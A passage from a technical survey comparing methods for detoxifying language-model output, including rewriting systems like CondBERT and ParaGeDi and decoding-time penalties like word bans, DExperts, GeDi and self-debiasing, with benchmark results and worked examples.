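The upper bound limits how far the label can favour a token, so the program mainly suppresses toxic tokens rather than promoting especially polite ones. Without the bound, 99% of outputs were non-toxic, but similarity dropped to 0.35 as the model began to produce made-up content. CondBERT's score table has a similar safeguard, a floor at zero, and the ParaGeDi result suggests that this floor matters.

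### What human graders found

The human grades that Dale and colleagues used to check their automatic scores also show how three of the programs compare. The researchers had removed incoherent originals from the sample, so the programs had a slightly easier task than in the automatic test. In the table, an output is perfect if all three of its graders gave it full marks for style, content and fluency.

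| Program | Style | Content | Fluency | Joint score | Perfect outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaGeDi | 93% | 65% | 91% | 55% | 20% |
| CondBERT | 91% | 64% | 86% | 50% | 14% |
| Mask and Infill | 75% | 59% | 62% | 27% | 1.5% |

ParaGeDi and CondBERT both beat Mask and Infill by statistically significant margins, but they differed significantly from each other only in fluency. The standard for a perfect output is strict, since it requires nine top marks from people who often disagreed, particularly about content. But CondBERT also did poorly by a looser standard. When Dale and colleagues checked the outputs themselves, they found that it had kept the meaning in fewer than 40% of sentences, compared with about half for ParaGeDi.

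CondBERT usually kept the sentence's structure but inserted the wrong word, often an antonym. "Selfish" became "misunderstood", and "to troll and harass" became "to try out and help". An editor's threat to "revert any stupid edits you make" became a promise to "not make any mistake about any edits you make". ParaGeDi rewrote sentences more freely. It changed "can someone please fix that crap?" to "Can someone please do that?", which is polite but no longer asks for a repair.

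Dale and colleagues attribute most of these errors to poor semantic understanding. The antonyms probably have a more specific cause. Words with opposite meanings appear in the same contexts ("a selfish editor", "a generous editor"), so a model that learns from context tends to give them similar embeddings, and reranking by similarity can't separate them. When two candidates fit the gap equally well, the penalty may then favour the kinder one, even if it reverses the point, because harsh judgements are more common in toxic text and tend to have positive scores, while words of praise score zero.

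The method still depends on rudeness being concentrated in a few words, most of which have neutral synonyms, as Dale and colleagues point out. Synonyms don't help with changing sentiment, which requires replacing a word like "terrible" with its opposite. On Yelp reviews, CondBERT's J was 0.338, below Mask and Infill's 0.420. Dale and colleagues didn't consider either of their programs ready for automatic use where meaning matters. They recommended using the programs to suggest rewordings to a human writer, or to clean up a chatbot's small talk, where a clumsy sentence does less harm than an insult.

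### Where rewriting stands now

In the same study, Dale and colleagues also tried what has since become the dominant approach, training a model directly on toxic sentences paired with polite versions. They searched a collection of 50 million paraphrases for pairs in which one sentence was much more toxic than the other, and found 500,000. About half of a sample were valid examples of detoxification. A paraphraser trained on these pairs made 42% of sentences non-toxic without any guidance, up from 15%, and using it inside ParaGeDi raised J from 0.50 to 0.54.

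PAN, a series of research competitions on text analysis, tested current methods in 2025. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes the task, which was to rewrite 600 toxic sentences in each of 15 languages, with 400 training pairs in nine of them. The organisers scored the results with automatic measures and later, for 100 sentences per language, with a language model trained on human judgements of toxicity and content. The English results for some of the systems were as follows.

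| System | J, automatic measures | J, language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.822 | 0.846 |
| GemDetox (Gemma 3, fine-tuned) | 0.734 | 0.871 |
| mT0, fine-tuned on pairs | 0.727 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4, instructions only | 0.708 | 0.858 |
| o3-mini, instructions only | 0.688 | 0.893 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.473 | 0.453 |
| Original sentence, unchanged | 0.353 | 0.370 |

These scores use different measures from those of 2021, so they aren't comparable with CondBERT's 0.50. The two columns also have different winners. The automatic measures compare each output with a human rewrite, which favours the human rewrites and lowers the score of any system that words its rewrites differently. In the judge's scores, o3-mini was level with the best team and ahead of the humans. Averaged over the nine languages with training pairs, though, the humans stayed slightly ahead under the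 judge too, by 0.822 to 0.812. GPT-4 and o3-mini are now old models, and current ones may well do better.

Deletion did badly by either measure, even with a list of 3,390 English words. It kept more of the original content than any real rewriting system, but it left sentences incomplete. For example, cutting the last word from "this whole article is crap" leaves "this whole article is". Its fluency was 0.66, compared with 0.89 for mT0.

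None of the 15 teams' systems lowers the logits of toxic tokens during generation, according to the organisers' descriptions. Several use a lexicon, a list of toxic words, to mark, hide or replace words in the text. This seems to help more in languages the model handles less well. One team used the fine-tuned mT0 unchanged for most languages, but replaced listed words in Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English) and combined replacement with mT0 in Japanese and Tatar. mT0 had not been trained for this task in any of these three languages. J rose from 0.351 to 0.449 in Hinglish, from 0.582 to 0.644 in Japanese, and from 0.580 to 0.617 in Tatar, the best Tatar result in the competition. Another team added lexical filtering to mT0 in all 15 languages. In the nine that mT0 had been trained on, the average rose from 0.675 to 0.676.

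Two teams used the general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini. One gave it three examples in the relevant language, and the other also gave it a copy of each sentence with the listed words masked. The version with masks scored worse in English (0.583 against 0.726) and slightly better on average in the six languages without training pairs (0.595 against 0.578). The prompts differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the differences are in the same direction as those for mT0.

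Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, tagged words from a lexicon, prompted mT0 to attend to them, and had it rewrite any output still classified as toxic. In English, their earlier system without a lexicon scored 0.80 for style accuracy and 0.85 for similarity. The final system raised style accuracy to 0.92, but they measured its similarity at only 0.60. The organisers measured 0.82, so the final system may have lost less meaning than the lower figure suggests. In the nine languages with training pairs, it averaged 0.612, below the 0.675 of mT0 without tags. The repeated rewriting sometimes produced "Please be kind" regardless of what the original said.

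The system that won on the automatic measures also used a lexicon. In *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, Dang and D'Elia (2025) fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and gave it each sentence with its listed rude words, three similar examples and instructions to work in steps. They didn't test the lexicon separately, so how much it helped is unknown. The system beat plain mT0 by only 0.01 in the nine languages with training pairs, but by 0.07 in the other six. Some of this lead may come from how they chose among three candidate rewrites. They describe scoring each one against a human rewrite, which wouldn't be available in real use.

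Its remaining errors partly resemble CondBERT's. When a sentence contained several insults, the program sometimes caught only some of them, most often in Hinglish. It also missed regional slang in Spanish. In French and Italian it replaced strong insults with words for "idiots", which are milder but still impolite. The prompt in *Text Detoxification* (2025) addresses the problem of multiple insults by telling a general-purpose model to identify every toxic element and warning that there may be more than one.

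## Labels, penalties and word bans compared on web-text prompts

CondBERT replaces a word or two in a finished sentence, whereas a model continuing a prompt has to choose every word and has no original to stay close to. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues compared a class label, a fixed table of token penalties and a word ban on this second task. All three reduced toxicity much less than the penalty did for CondBERT.

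### The prompts and the methods

The prompts come from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues scored its sentences with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, because a plain random sample would have contained few toxic ones. They used the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt. Of the prompts, 21,744 were toxic and 77,272 were not.

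Many of the non-toxic prompts are the openings of toxic sentences. Half of the full sentences scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, so even if every toxic prompt came from one of them, over 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts must have too. A model that continues such a prompt as its author did will write something toxic.

The researchers used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, as the base model and drew the usual 25 continuations per prompt. For the label, they put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" token in front of each of about 150,000 randomly chosen web documents, trained GPT-2 on them for three passes, and then placed the "non-toxic" token before each prompt. For the fixed table, they used vocabulary shifting at triple strength. The word ban blocked a public list of about 400 swear words and slurs.

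They also tried two methods that needed more computation. One was further training on the same roughly 150,000 clean documents they had used for vocabulary shifting. The other, PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), attaches a toxicity classifier to GPT-2's internal state and adjusts that state during generation to lower the classifier's toxicity estimate. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2.

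| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, no prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| "Non-toxic" token | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Word ban | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Further training on clean text | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
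| PPLM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The label barely changed the results, and vocabulary shifting and the ban did only a little better, partly because both measures take the worst of 25 continuations, which hides moderate improvements. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk and the continuations were independent, the unmodified model's 0.88 probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean that 8.1% of single continuations were toxic. The figure would be 7.1% with the label, 6.4% with the ban, 6.2% with vocabulary shifting and 3.5% after further training. On this rough estimate, vocabulary shifting prevented nearly a quarter of toxic continuations, still far less than the nearly four fifths of toxic outputs that the penalty prevented in CondBERT.

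PPLM's lead is partly due to how it was tested. Because it was so slow, Gehman and colleagues ran it on only 10,000 prompts and drew 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. Unmodified GPT-2 would also have scored better with 10 continuations. If continuations of the same prompt are independent, its probability of toxicity could have been as low as 0.57 on toxic prompts and 0.23 on non-toxic ones, not far above PPLM's 0.49 and 0.17. PPLM also ran on a larger GPT-2 and sampled from only the ten most probable tokens.

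Later tests found smaller gains on toxic prompts. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) applied PPLM to a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The model's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.72 to 0.66 on toxic prompts and from 0.47 to 0.37 on the others. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) found that average toxicity on very toxic prompts fell only from 0.49 to 0.46.

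### A weak label and a better test

The label was weak even without a prompt, lowering expected maximum toxicity by only 0.02 when there was no earlier text to counteract it. Its result on web-text prompts therefore doesn't prove that context outweighs a label.

The training data probably explain this. Only 2.1% of OpenWebText documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher. If Gehman and colleagues used that threshold, as they did elsewhere, about 98% of their random sample had the "non-toxic" token. A label that is nearly always the same provides at most 0.15 bits of information per document on average, spread over more than a hundred tokens. Each label also applied to a whole document, whereas the more successful labels from Korbak and colleagues applied to single sentences and were present throughout pretraining.

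The same study contains a better test of a label, though Gehman and colleagues did not present it as one. They ran five untouched models on the prompts:

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| CTRL-WIKI | 0.71 | 0.49 |

According to the paper's description of the set-up, CTRL-WIKI is the ordinary CTRL model with the control code for Wikipedia in front of the text, while the row called CTRL uses the code for web links. The last two rows therefore compare two labels in the same network, which learned both during pretraining. Another passage in the paper, however, describes CTRL-WIKI as trained only on Wikipedia.

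Without a prompt, CTRL with the Wikipedia code (CTRL-WIKI) was much less toxic than any of the other models. After a prompt of about a dozen tokens, its advantage over the web code shrank to 0.02 or 0.03. This is direct evidence that context can override a label that works well without it. It also limits what one can conclude from the low toxicity that Gao and colleagues got by prompting with Wikipedia's address alone. However, the Wikipedia code names a source that is only incidentally polite, and a code for politeness itself might have worked better after a prompt.

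The model that Welbl and colleagues trained on C4 shows a similar pattern. C4 is a collection of web text whose makers removed every page containing any word on a banned list. Without a prompt, the model's expected maximum toxicity was 0.35, compared with 0.44 for GPT-2. On toxic prompts, it scored 0.72 and GPT-2 scored 0.75. The two models differ in size and many other ways, so this comparison is rougher than the one between CTRL's two codes.

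### When the rude word is the likely one

Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more for toxicity from every model, including the detoxified ones. For the five untouched models alone, there were 1,225 such prompts, which later researchers use as a "challenging" test set. Many are toxic themselves. The harmless-looking ones include unfinished set phrases, like the earlier "full of", and prompts with an opening quotation mark, perhaps because people are ruder in quoted speech than in the prose around it.

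GPT-2 produced more swear words when the prompt contained more of them, but the correlation was only 0.17. Rude prompts therefore do not work simply by getting the model to repeat their words, and the number of swear words in a prompt is a poor predictor of the number in the text that follows.

Xu and colleagues concluded that toxic tokens tend to be in the tail of the model's distribution, among the least probable 10% or 20%. They had GPT-2 Large and CTRL write up to 200 tokens in response to each of 5,000 neutral story ideas, such as "Write a happy story about a dog", and varied the decoding method. With nucleus sampling, toxicity stayed level as p increased, then began to rise at about 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for CTRL.

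They also found that GPT-2's stories were more toxic than its training text, averaging about 0.21 against 0.13. They attribute this to GPT-2 spreading its probability more evenly than real text does, so that sampling picks rare tokens too often. They report that toxicity rises with k in top-k sampling, but their figures for k of 10, 20 and 40 are 0.216, 0.206 and 0.209, so any increase must come at larger values of k.

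On the 5,000 most toxic prompts from Gehman and colleagues, the trends reversed. Toxicity fell slightly as k grew, from 0.492 at k = 10 to 0.470 at k = 40, because the toxic tokens were among the most probable and a larger k added milder alternatives. Beam search made the output considerably more toxic, especially with wider beams.

This may help to explain why a small fixed penalty had so little effect. After a neutral opening, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 already discards most of the toxic tokens, so the penalty has few left to act on. After a toxic opening, the same truncation keeps the rude token and discards the alternatives. The small penalty in the earlier vocabulary-shifting example would then leave "crap" as the most probable token. Many prompts lie between these extremes, which would account for the modest gains on both groups.

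### Why the penalty did more for CondBERT

CondBERT also operated in toxic contexts, so context alone cannot explain why its penalty had a much larger effect than vocabulary shifting. The most obvious difference is the size of the penalty. With the earlier counts for "crap", CondBERT's code gives a penalty of 38, while vocabulary shifting gives 1.23.

Gehman and colleagues reported toxicity at only one penalty strength. They also measured how well the adjusted model predicted ordinary web text, and its perplexity rose from 18.04 to 18.13 at single strength and 19.00 at triple strength. A stronger penalty might therefore have been possible without making prediction much worse. The word ban partly tests whether more strength would have reduced toxicity, because a ban is an infinitely strong penalty. Toxic prompts still scored 0.68 with the ban, so a stronger penalty on the listed words would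 not have helped. The experiment did not test a full table of graded scores at CondBERT's strength.

The ban's result suggests a second explanation, that a model can write something toxic without using any listed word. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) tested the same list on the largest GPT-2. They generated one continuation for each of the 1,225 challenging prompts and measured several kinds of toxicity.

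| Share of continuations scoring at least 0.5 | Untouched | Word ban | Further training on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 61.1% | 44.5% | 51.5% |
| Profanity | 53.5% | 34.8% | 44.4% |
| Identity attacks | 18.2% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Threats | 16.2% | 15.4% | 12.7% |

The word ban removed about a third of the profanity but almost none of the threats, because a sentence like "I'm going to hunt you down" contains no word that belongs on a list. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) objects to vocabulary shifting on the same grounds, because the method gives a token one connotation whatever the context. CondBERT hardly faces this problem, because its test sentences were already rude and it changes only the words that a classifier has marked.

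The ban also looks better here than in the original experiment. It removed 27% of toxic continuations and did better than further training, which had come out ahead in the original experiment. One reason is that Schick and colleagues did not take the worst of 25 continuations. Another is that they used only 10,000 clean documents for the further training, far fewer than Gehman and colleagues.

The contrast also arises partly because Perspective scores a whole continuation, so its score can depend on combinations of words, whereas the penalty treats each token separately. This cannot explain the whole contrast, since the classifier that graded CondBERT also scored full sentences. But it suggests that full sentences should be scored during generation too, as in a filter that Welbl and colleagues tested. Their program generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate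 BERT classifier scored below 0.01, or the least toxic of the four if none did. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.72 to 0.42 on toxic prompts and from 0.47 to 0.25 on the others, far more than with any fixed list or table. Some of that gain may come from the filter and Perspective making the same mistakes, because both were trained on people's ratings of online comments.

Perspective's labels for these texts are also doubtful. Welbl and colleagues point out that 20 tokens can be too few to judge, and that cutting a text off at a fixed length can leave part of a harmless word that looks like an insult. Schick and colleagues had people read unmodified GPT-2's continuations of 100 challenging prompts. The readers labelled 39% toxic, while Perspective labelled 69% toxic.

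Finally, free continuation offers far more chances to fail. CondBERT usually fills one or two gaps. With 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, GPT-2 chooses up to 500 tokens per prompt, and one bad choice can decide the score. If a model picks a rude token once in 250 steps on average, 87% of sets of 500 steps will contain at least one. A penalty that makes rude tokens four times rarer lowers this only to 39%. A penalty applied at each step also doesn't take later tokens into account, as in the "full of" example.

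The closest test of this last explanation comes from a method that keeps a fixed table and adds lookahead. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, give every token one weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and estimate the probability that a text is non-toxic as the product of its tokens' weights. The weights are equivalent to a fixed table because each token's score, $-\ln w$, never changes with the context. They then train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of text model, to imitate the language model. With this simpler model, the program can average the product exactly over all possible continuations without generating any of them. At each step, the program multiplies a candidate token's probability by the resulting estimate of the probability that the finished text will be non-toxic.

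On GPT-2 Large and Google's Gemma 2B, Weng and colleagues' method reduced toxicity more than methods that use neural classifiers, and it took only about 10% more time than ordinary generation. A fixed score per token can evidently work well if the program also estimates how the sentence will continue. But Weng and colleagues fitted their weights to the toxicity of whole texts instead of counting words, so this lookahead may not explain all of the improvement. To measure how much each factor contributes, researchers would have to test the same table of token scores at the same strength on both gap-filling and free continuation, which none of these studies did.

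### The same questions on newer models

Toxic prompts still strongly affect more recent models. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 responded to toxic prompts with toxic text with a probability above 98%, while their responses to non-toxic prompts were mostly non-toxic. Ko and colleagues ran the challenging prompts on Llama-2-7B and measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.87. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably, still scored 0.73 and produced at least one toxic continuation for 89% of the prompts.

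Ko and colleagues also ran the closest test to a repeat of the word ban on a newer model. They added a ban on 403 words to their own method, which scores each candidate token in its context. At its weakest setting, that method hardly changes Llama-2, so adding the ban shows roughly what the ban does alone. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.83 to 0.52, a much larger drop than GPT-2's from 0.75 to 0.68. The challenging prompts probably account for much of the difference, because they mostly provoke swearing, which the list covers.

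The word ban made the text much less fluent, raising perplexity under a larger Llama model from 5.7 to 14.2. Part of that rise reflects perplexity's bias against detoxification, but the context-based method at full strength reached a lower toxicity, 0.43, with a perplexity of only 7.2. Adding the ban to that setting reduced toxicity further, to 0.18, but raised perplexity to 19.7.

Plain instructions, now the usual substitute for a label, can increase toxicity. *CLEAR* (2025) tested OPT-2.7B, a model without instruction training, on the 1,000 most toxic prompts. The model's output was more toxic when the prompt was preceded by an instruction not to write toxic text, as an earlier study had found. Schick and colleagues had suggested a reason in 2021. A reader who sees "The following text is not racist" expects text that could be mistaken for racist, and a model trained to predict text would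 learn the same association. Models with instruction training may respond differently.

More recent comparisons tend to leave out the simple methods. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) compares later decoding methods on challenging prompts, with models up to Llama 3.1-8B, but includes no label, fixed penalty or word ban. In its tests, the method from Ko and colleagues hardly worked at a temperature of 0.1, because nearly all the probability was already on a few tokens and moderate changes to the logits could not shift it. A fixed penalty subtracted after dividing the logits by the temperature would have the same problem, since a temperature of 0.1 turns a logit lead of 2 for "crap" into a lead of 20.

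## Scoring tokens in their context instead of from a fixed table

A fixed table gives "stupid" the same penalty in "I made a stupid mistake" as in "you and your stupid friends". Several methods avoid this by computing the score afresh at every step from the text so far. The penalty keeps its form, but the score now depends on the context $x$ as well as on the token $i$:

$$u_i' = u_i - \lambda\, s_i(x)$$

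The score can come from a second language model, a classifier that reads the text with the candidate token attached, or the internal state of the model generating the text.

### Subtracting a toxic model

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, trained two extra copies of GPT-2 on comments from Jigsaw's 2019 competition. One copy, the "expert", learned from about 1.4 million comments that no rater had marked as toxic. The other, the "anti-expert", learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had marked. While an untouched GPT-2 generates text, all three models read the same context, and the program combines their logits:

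$$u_i' = u_i + \alpha\,(u_i^{+} - u_i^{-})$$

Here $u^{+}$ comes from the clean model and $u^{-}$ from the toxic one, and the main experiments used $\alpha = 2$. Apart from a constant that is the same for every token, this is a penalty of strength $\alpha$ with the score

$$s_i(x) = \ln\frac{p^{-}(i \mid x)}{p^{+}(i \mid x)}$$

The formula closely resembles the log-odds computed from word counts in toxic and neutral text, but the two models estimate how common a token is after this particular context, whereas counting gives an average over all contexts.

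Suppose the clean model gives "stupid" a probability of 4% both after "I made a" and after "you and your", while the toxic model gives it 6% in the first context and 48% in the second. The ratios are 1.5 and 12, so the scores are 0.41 and 2.48, and the penalties at $\alpha = 2$ are 0.8 and 5.0. Compared with a word to which both models assign the same probability, "stupid" becomes 2.25 times less probable in the first context and 144 times less probable in the second. A fixed table with the earlier score of 2.11 and the same $\alpha$ would make it 68 times less probable in both.

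The score has no floor at zero, so tokens that the clean model prefers get a bonus. If the two models differed in anything besides toxicity, the program would amplify that difference too, so Liu and colleagues trained both on the same kind of comments. They also tested a version that used unmodified GPT-2 in place of the clean model. It still reduced toxicity, but its text was less fluent and more repetitive, probably because the two models then also differed in the ways that online comments differ from ordinary web pages.

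The main test used GPT-2 Large, 10,000 non-toxic prompts and the usual 25 continuations for each.

| System | Expected maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| Clean model on its own | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| Further training on clean web text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| Toxic model subtracted, no clean model | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 |
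| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |

The extra models can be small and need little training data. With the smallest GPT-2 in both roles, expected maximum toxicity was 0.302, slightly lower than with the large ones, and about 650 toxic comments were enough to match GeDi. The method also works on a model available only through a commercial service, provided the service returns token probabilities. On the smallest GPT-3, with access to only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, it lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293.

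Human judges saw a smaller effect, rating DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only about 10% more often than the reverse in pairwise comparisons. The prompts were harmless, so most continuations by either system were probably harmless too, and random pairs rarely include the most toxic of 25 continuations.

Liu and colleagues applied nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 before adjusting the logits, so when a rude token has a probability above 90% in its context, it is the only candidate left and the adjustment cannot stop it.

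### Two labels and Bayes' rule

GeDi, the method that ParaGeDi adapts for rewriting, needs only one extra model. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2021), in *GeDi*, trained a GPT-2 of 345 million parameters on Jigsaw's comments with a control code for "clean" or "dirty" in front of each. At every step the program runs this model once with each code. It then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely the text would be to carry the "clean" code if it continued with token $w$:

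$$P(\text{clean} \mid x, w) = \frac{P(x, w \mid \text{clean})^{1/t}}{P(x, w \mid \text{clean})^{1/t} + P(x, w \mid \text{dirty})^{1/t}}$$

The program multiplies the original model's probability for $w$ by the estimate $P(\text{clean} \mid x, w)$ raised to the power $\omega$, so the score is $-\ln P(\text{clean} \mid x, w)$ and the strength is $\omega$. Krause and colleagues used $\omega = 30$ for GPT-2.

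The exponent $1/t$, where $t$ is the length of the text in tokens, is a practical fix. Without it, evidence from earlier words accumulates until the estimate is close to 0 or 1 for every candidate. But the exponent also dilutes the evidence from the new word. In the example, suppose both codes make the words before "stupid" equally likely, and the dirty code makes "stupid" 12 times as likely as the clean one does. As the fourth token of a text, "stupid" gets an estimate of 0.35, against 0.5 for a neutral word. Raised to the 30th power, that difference amounts to a penalty of 10.7. As the twentieth token, it gets 0.47, and the penalty is only 1.9. This dilution helps explain why $\omega$ has to be so large, and it means that an equally insulting word gets a smaller penalty later in a text.

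Krause and colleagues added a filter that discards the tokens with the lowest estimates. When they tuned each version to similar perplexity, a classifier judged 13% of outputs toxic with the weighting alone, 24% with the filter alone and 8% with both.

### Subtracting a prompt for toxic text

Self-debiasing, by Schick and colleagues, needs no training at all. The program runs the same model twice, once on the ordinary context and once with a sentence in front announcing that the text contains, for example, rude or disrespectful language. For each word it takes the difference

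$$\Delta = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{announcement}, x)$$

If the announcement makes a word more likely, $\Delta$ is negative and the program multiplies the word's probability by $e^{\lambda\Delta}$. Other words keep their probabilities, apart from the final rescaling. Schick and colleagues never let the factor fall below 0.01, because a probability of zero would make perplexity infinite. The penalty lowers the word's logit by $\lambda$ times the increase in its probability, up to a maximum of ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

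To complete the example, suppose the untouched model gives "stupid" a probability of 5% after "I made a" and 20% after "you and your". Suppose also that the announcement raises these to 6% and 48%. The table compares the penalties.

| Method and strength | "I made a stupid" | "you and your stupid" |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed table, 2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| DExperts, 2 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| GeDi, 30 | 1.6 | 10.7 |
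| Self-debiasing, 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 (the maximum) |

The strengths are on different scales, so only the contrast within a row is meaningful.

Self-debiasing uses the difference between two probabilities, whereas DExperts uses their ratio, and this affects the penalties for both rare and very likely words. If the announcement raises a rare insult from 0.1% to 1%, the ratio is 10, but the difference is only 0.009 and the penalty at $\lambda = 100$ is 0.9. A word already at 99%, like "upid" after "st" in the earlier example, can rise by at most one percentage point, so its penalty at the same $\lambda$ is at most 1 and its probability stays at 97% or more. The method is therefore weakest where the context has already made the rude word nearly certain. In one published example, the prompt ended in the middle of an abusive threat, and the continuation at $\lambda = 10$ was identical to the one generated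 without the method.

On average it still worked well. Schick and colleagues generated one continuation for each of the 1,225 challenging prompts with GPT-2 XL:

| Strength $\lambda$ | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| 10 | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| 50 | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| 100 | 29.5% | 21.4 |

The weakest setting did about as well as the word ban, which left 44.5%. Human readers judged 100 pairs of continuations, and the strongest setting cut the share they found toxic from 39% to 20%. They also rated its text slightly more fluent (87% against 83%). However, Schick and colleagues concede that the method often suppresses harmless words.

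The announcement helps only if the model can detect the attribute it describes. Schick and colleagues tested this by having models answer yes or no to whether a text had a given attribute, such as containing a threat. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, GPT-2 XL was right 73% of the time on average, and the largest model tested, an 11-billion-parameter T5, 87%.

For a small model, a second set of weights may therefore be a better source of contrast than a prompt. In *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, Park and Rudzicz (2022) kept the decay factor $e^{\lambda\Delta}$ with $\lambda = 100$, but replaced the announcement with a copy of the smallest GPT-2 that they had trained further on toxic web pages. On the challenging prompts, toxic continuations fell from 38.9% to 29.5%, slightly below the 31.7% achieved with the announcement. Further training on clean pages alone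 reduced the figure much more, to 11.2%, and subtracting a toxic copy from that clean model reduced it to 5.75%.

### What the difference adds to a label

GeDi and self-debiasing both start from signals that earlier experiments found weak, a control code and a plain description. Taking the difference between two conditions strengthens such a signal because it removes what they have in common. Krause and colleagues showed this with a model trained on positive and negative movie reviews. When the model continued the openings of book chapters directly under a label, readers said that 61% of its texts resembled movie reviews. Both labels made words like "cinematic" more likely, so taking the difference cancelled that shared effect. Using the difference to steer GPT-2 XL reduced the share of texts resembling reviews to below 5%. It also raised the share with the intended sentiment, from 62% to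 96% for positive and from 76% to 96% for negative.

The evidence on toxicity is less clear. The table compares greedy decoding from unmodified GPT-2 XL, the model with "clean" and "dirty" codes used directly, and GPT-2 XL steered by the difference between those codes. The human judges read continuations of 100 prompts that were harmless but tended to lead to toxic text.

| System | Toxic, non-toxic prompts (Perspective) | Toxic, toxic prompts (Perspective) | Toxic, provoking prompts (human judges) |
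|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched GPT-2 XL | 5% | 79% | 60% |
| "Clean" code used directly | 10% | 83% | 37% |
| Difference between the codes (GeDi) | 1% | 67% | 27% |

According to Perspective, taking the difference reduced toxicity but using the label directly did not. According to the human judges, using the label directly achieved most of GeDi's reduction, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Using the label directly was also at a disadvantage because it relied on a smaller model that had learned to write like a commenter. GeDi amplifies the difference with $\omega = 30$, and no version tested the difference without amplification. The movie reviews are therefore better evidence than the toxicity results that taking a difference helps.

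The figure of 79% for toxic prompts is suspiciously high, because the results of Gehman and colleagues imply that only about 8% of single continuations by the smallest GPT-2 were toxic after such prompts. Perspective may have scored the prompt along with the continuation. If so, no method could have lowered the figure much, and the small drop to 67% is weak evidence of how well GeDi works after toxic prompts.

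A sentiment test by Liu and colleagues shows more clearly what happens in hostile contexts. They collected 2,500 prompts, each of which GPT-2 Large had continued negatively 25 times out of 25, and tried to steer the model towards positive continuations.

| System | Positive continuations after negative openings |
|---|---|
| Untouched GPT-2 Large | 0% |
| Negative model subtracted, no positive model | 4% |
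| Further training on positive web text | 14% |
| CTRL with a code for five-star reviews | 19% |
| GeDi | 27% |
| DExperts | 36% |
| Positive model on its own | 44% |

Even at $\alpha = 3.2$, DExperts failed to overcome the context in nearly two thirds of continuations. The positive model alone did better, but Liu and colleagues note that it described every subject as a film, and its perplexity was 64, compared with 46 for DExperts. Subtracting the negative model alone hardly worked, because moving away from negative text doesn't necessarily lead to positive text. Avoiding toxicity is easier in this respect, because any non-toxic text will do.

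### Scoring each candidate with a classifier

A classifier can also score the candidate tokens directly. *MIL-Decoding* (Zhang and Wan, 2023) begins with a comment from Jigsaw's collection that complains about people who "give a crap about that stupid book". Zhang and Wan regard most of the comment as venting and attribute its toxicity to "crap" and "stupid". Jigsaw's labels don't show which words are toxic because they apply to whole comments.

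Multiple-instance learning, the "MIL" in the title, is used for data like this, where labels apply to groups rather than to their individual members. Zhang and Wan trained a small network to score the toxicity of each token in the context of its comment, then predict the comment's label from those scores alone. To predict well, the network has to give high scores to the tokens that make comments toxic. They trained it on about 2 million non-toxic comments and 250,000 toxic ones, without any labels for individual tokens.

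During generation, the program takes the most probable tokens, attaches each to the text in turn, and reads off the score of the last token. Harmless words next to an insult tend to get some of the blame, so the program sets scores below 0.1 to zero. It then subtracts the rest:

$$P = \mathrm{softmax}(P_{\text{LM}} - \lambda P_{\text{tox}}), \qquad \lambda = 2.5$$

The paper defines $P_{\text{LM}}$ as probabilities, but the program presumably uses logits there. With probabilities, the language model's preference alone could make one token at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as another, which would produce gibberish.

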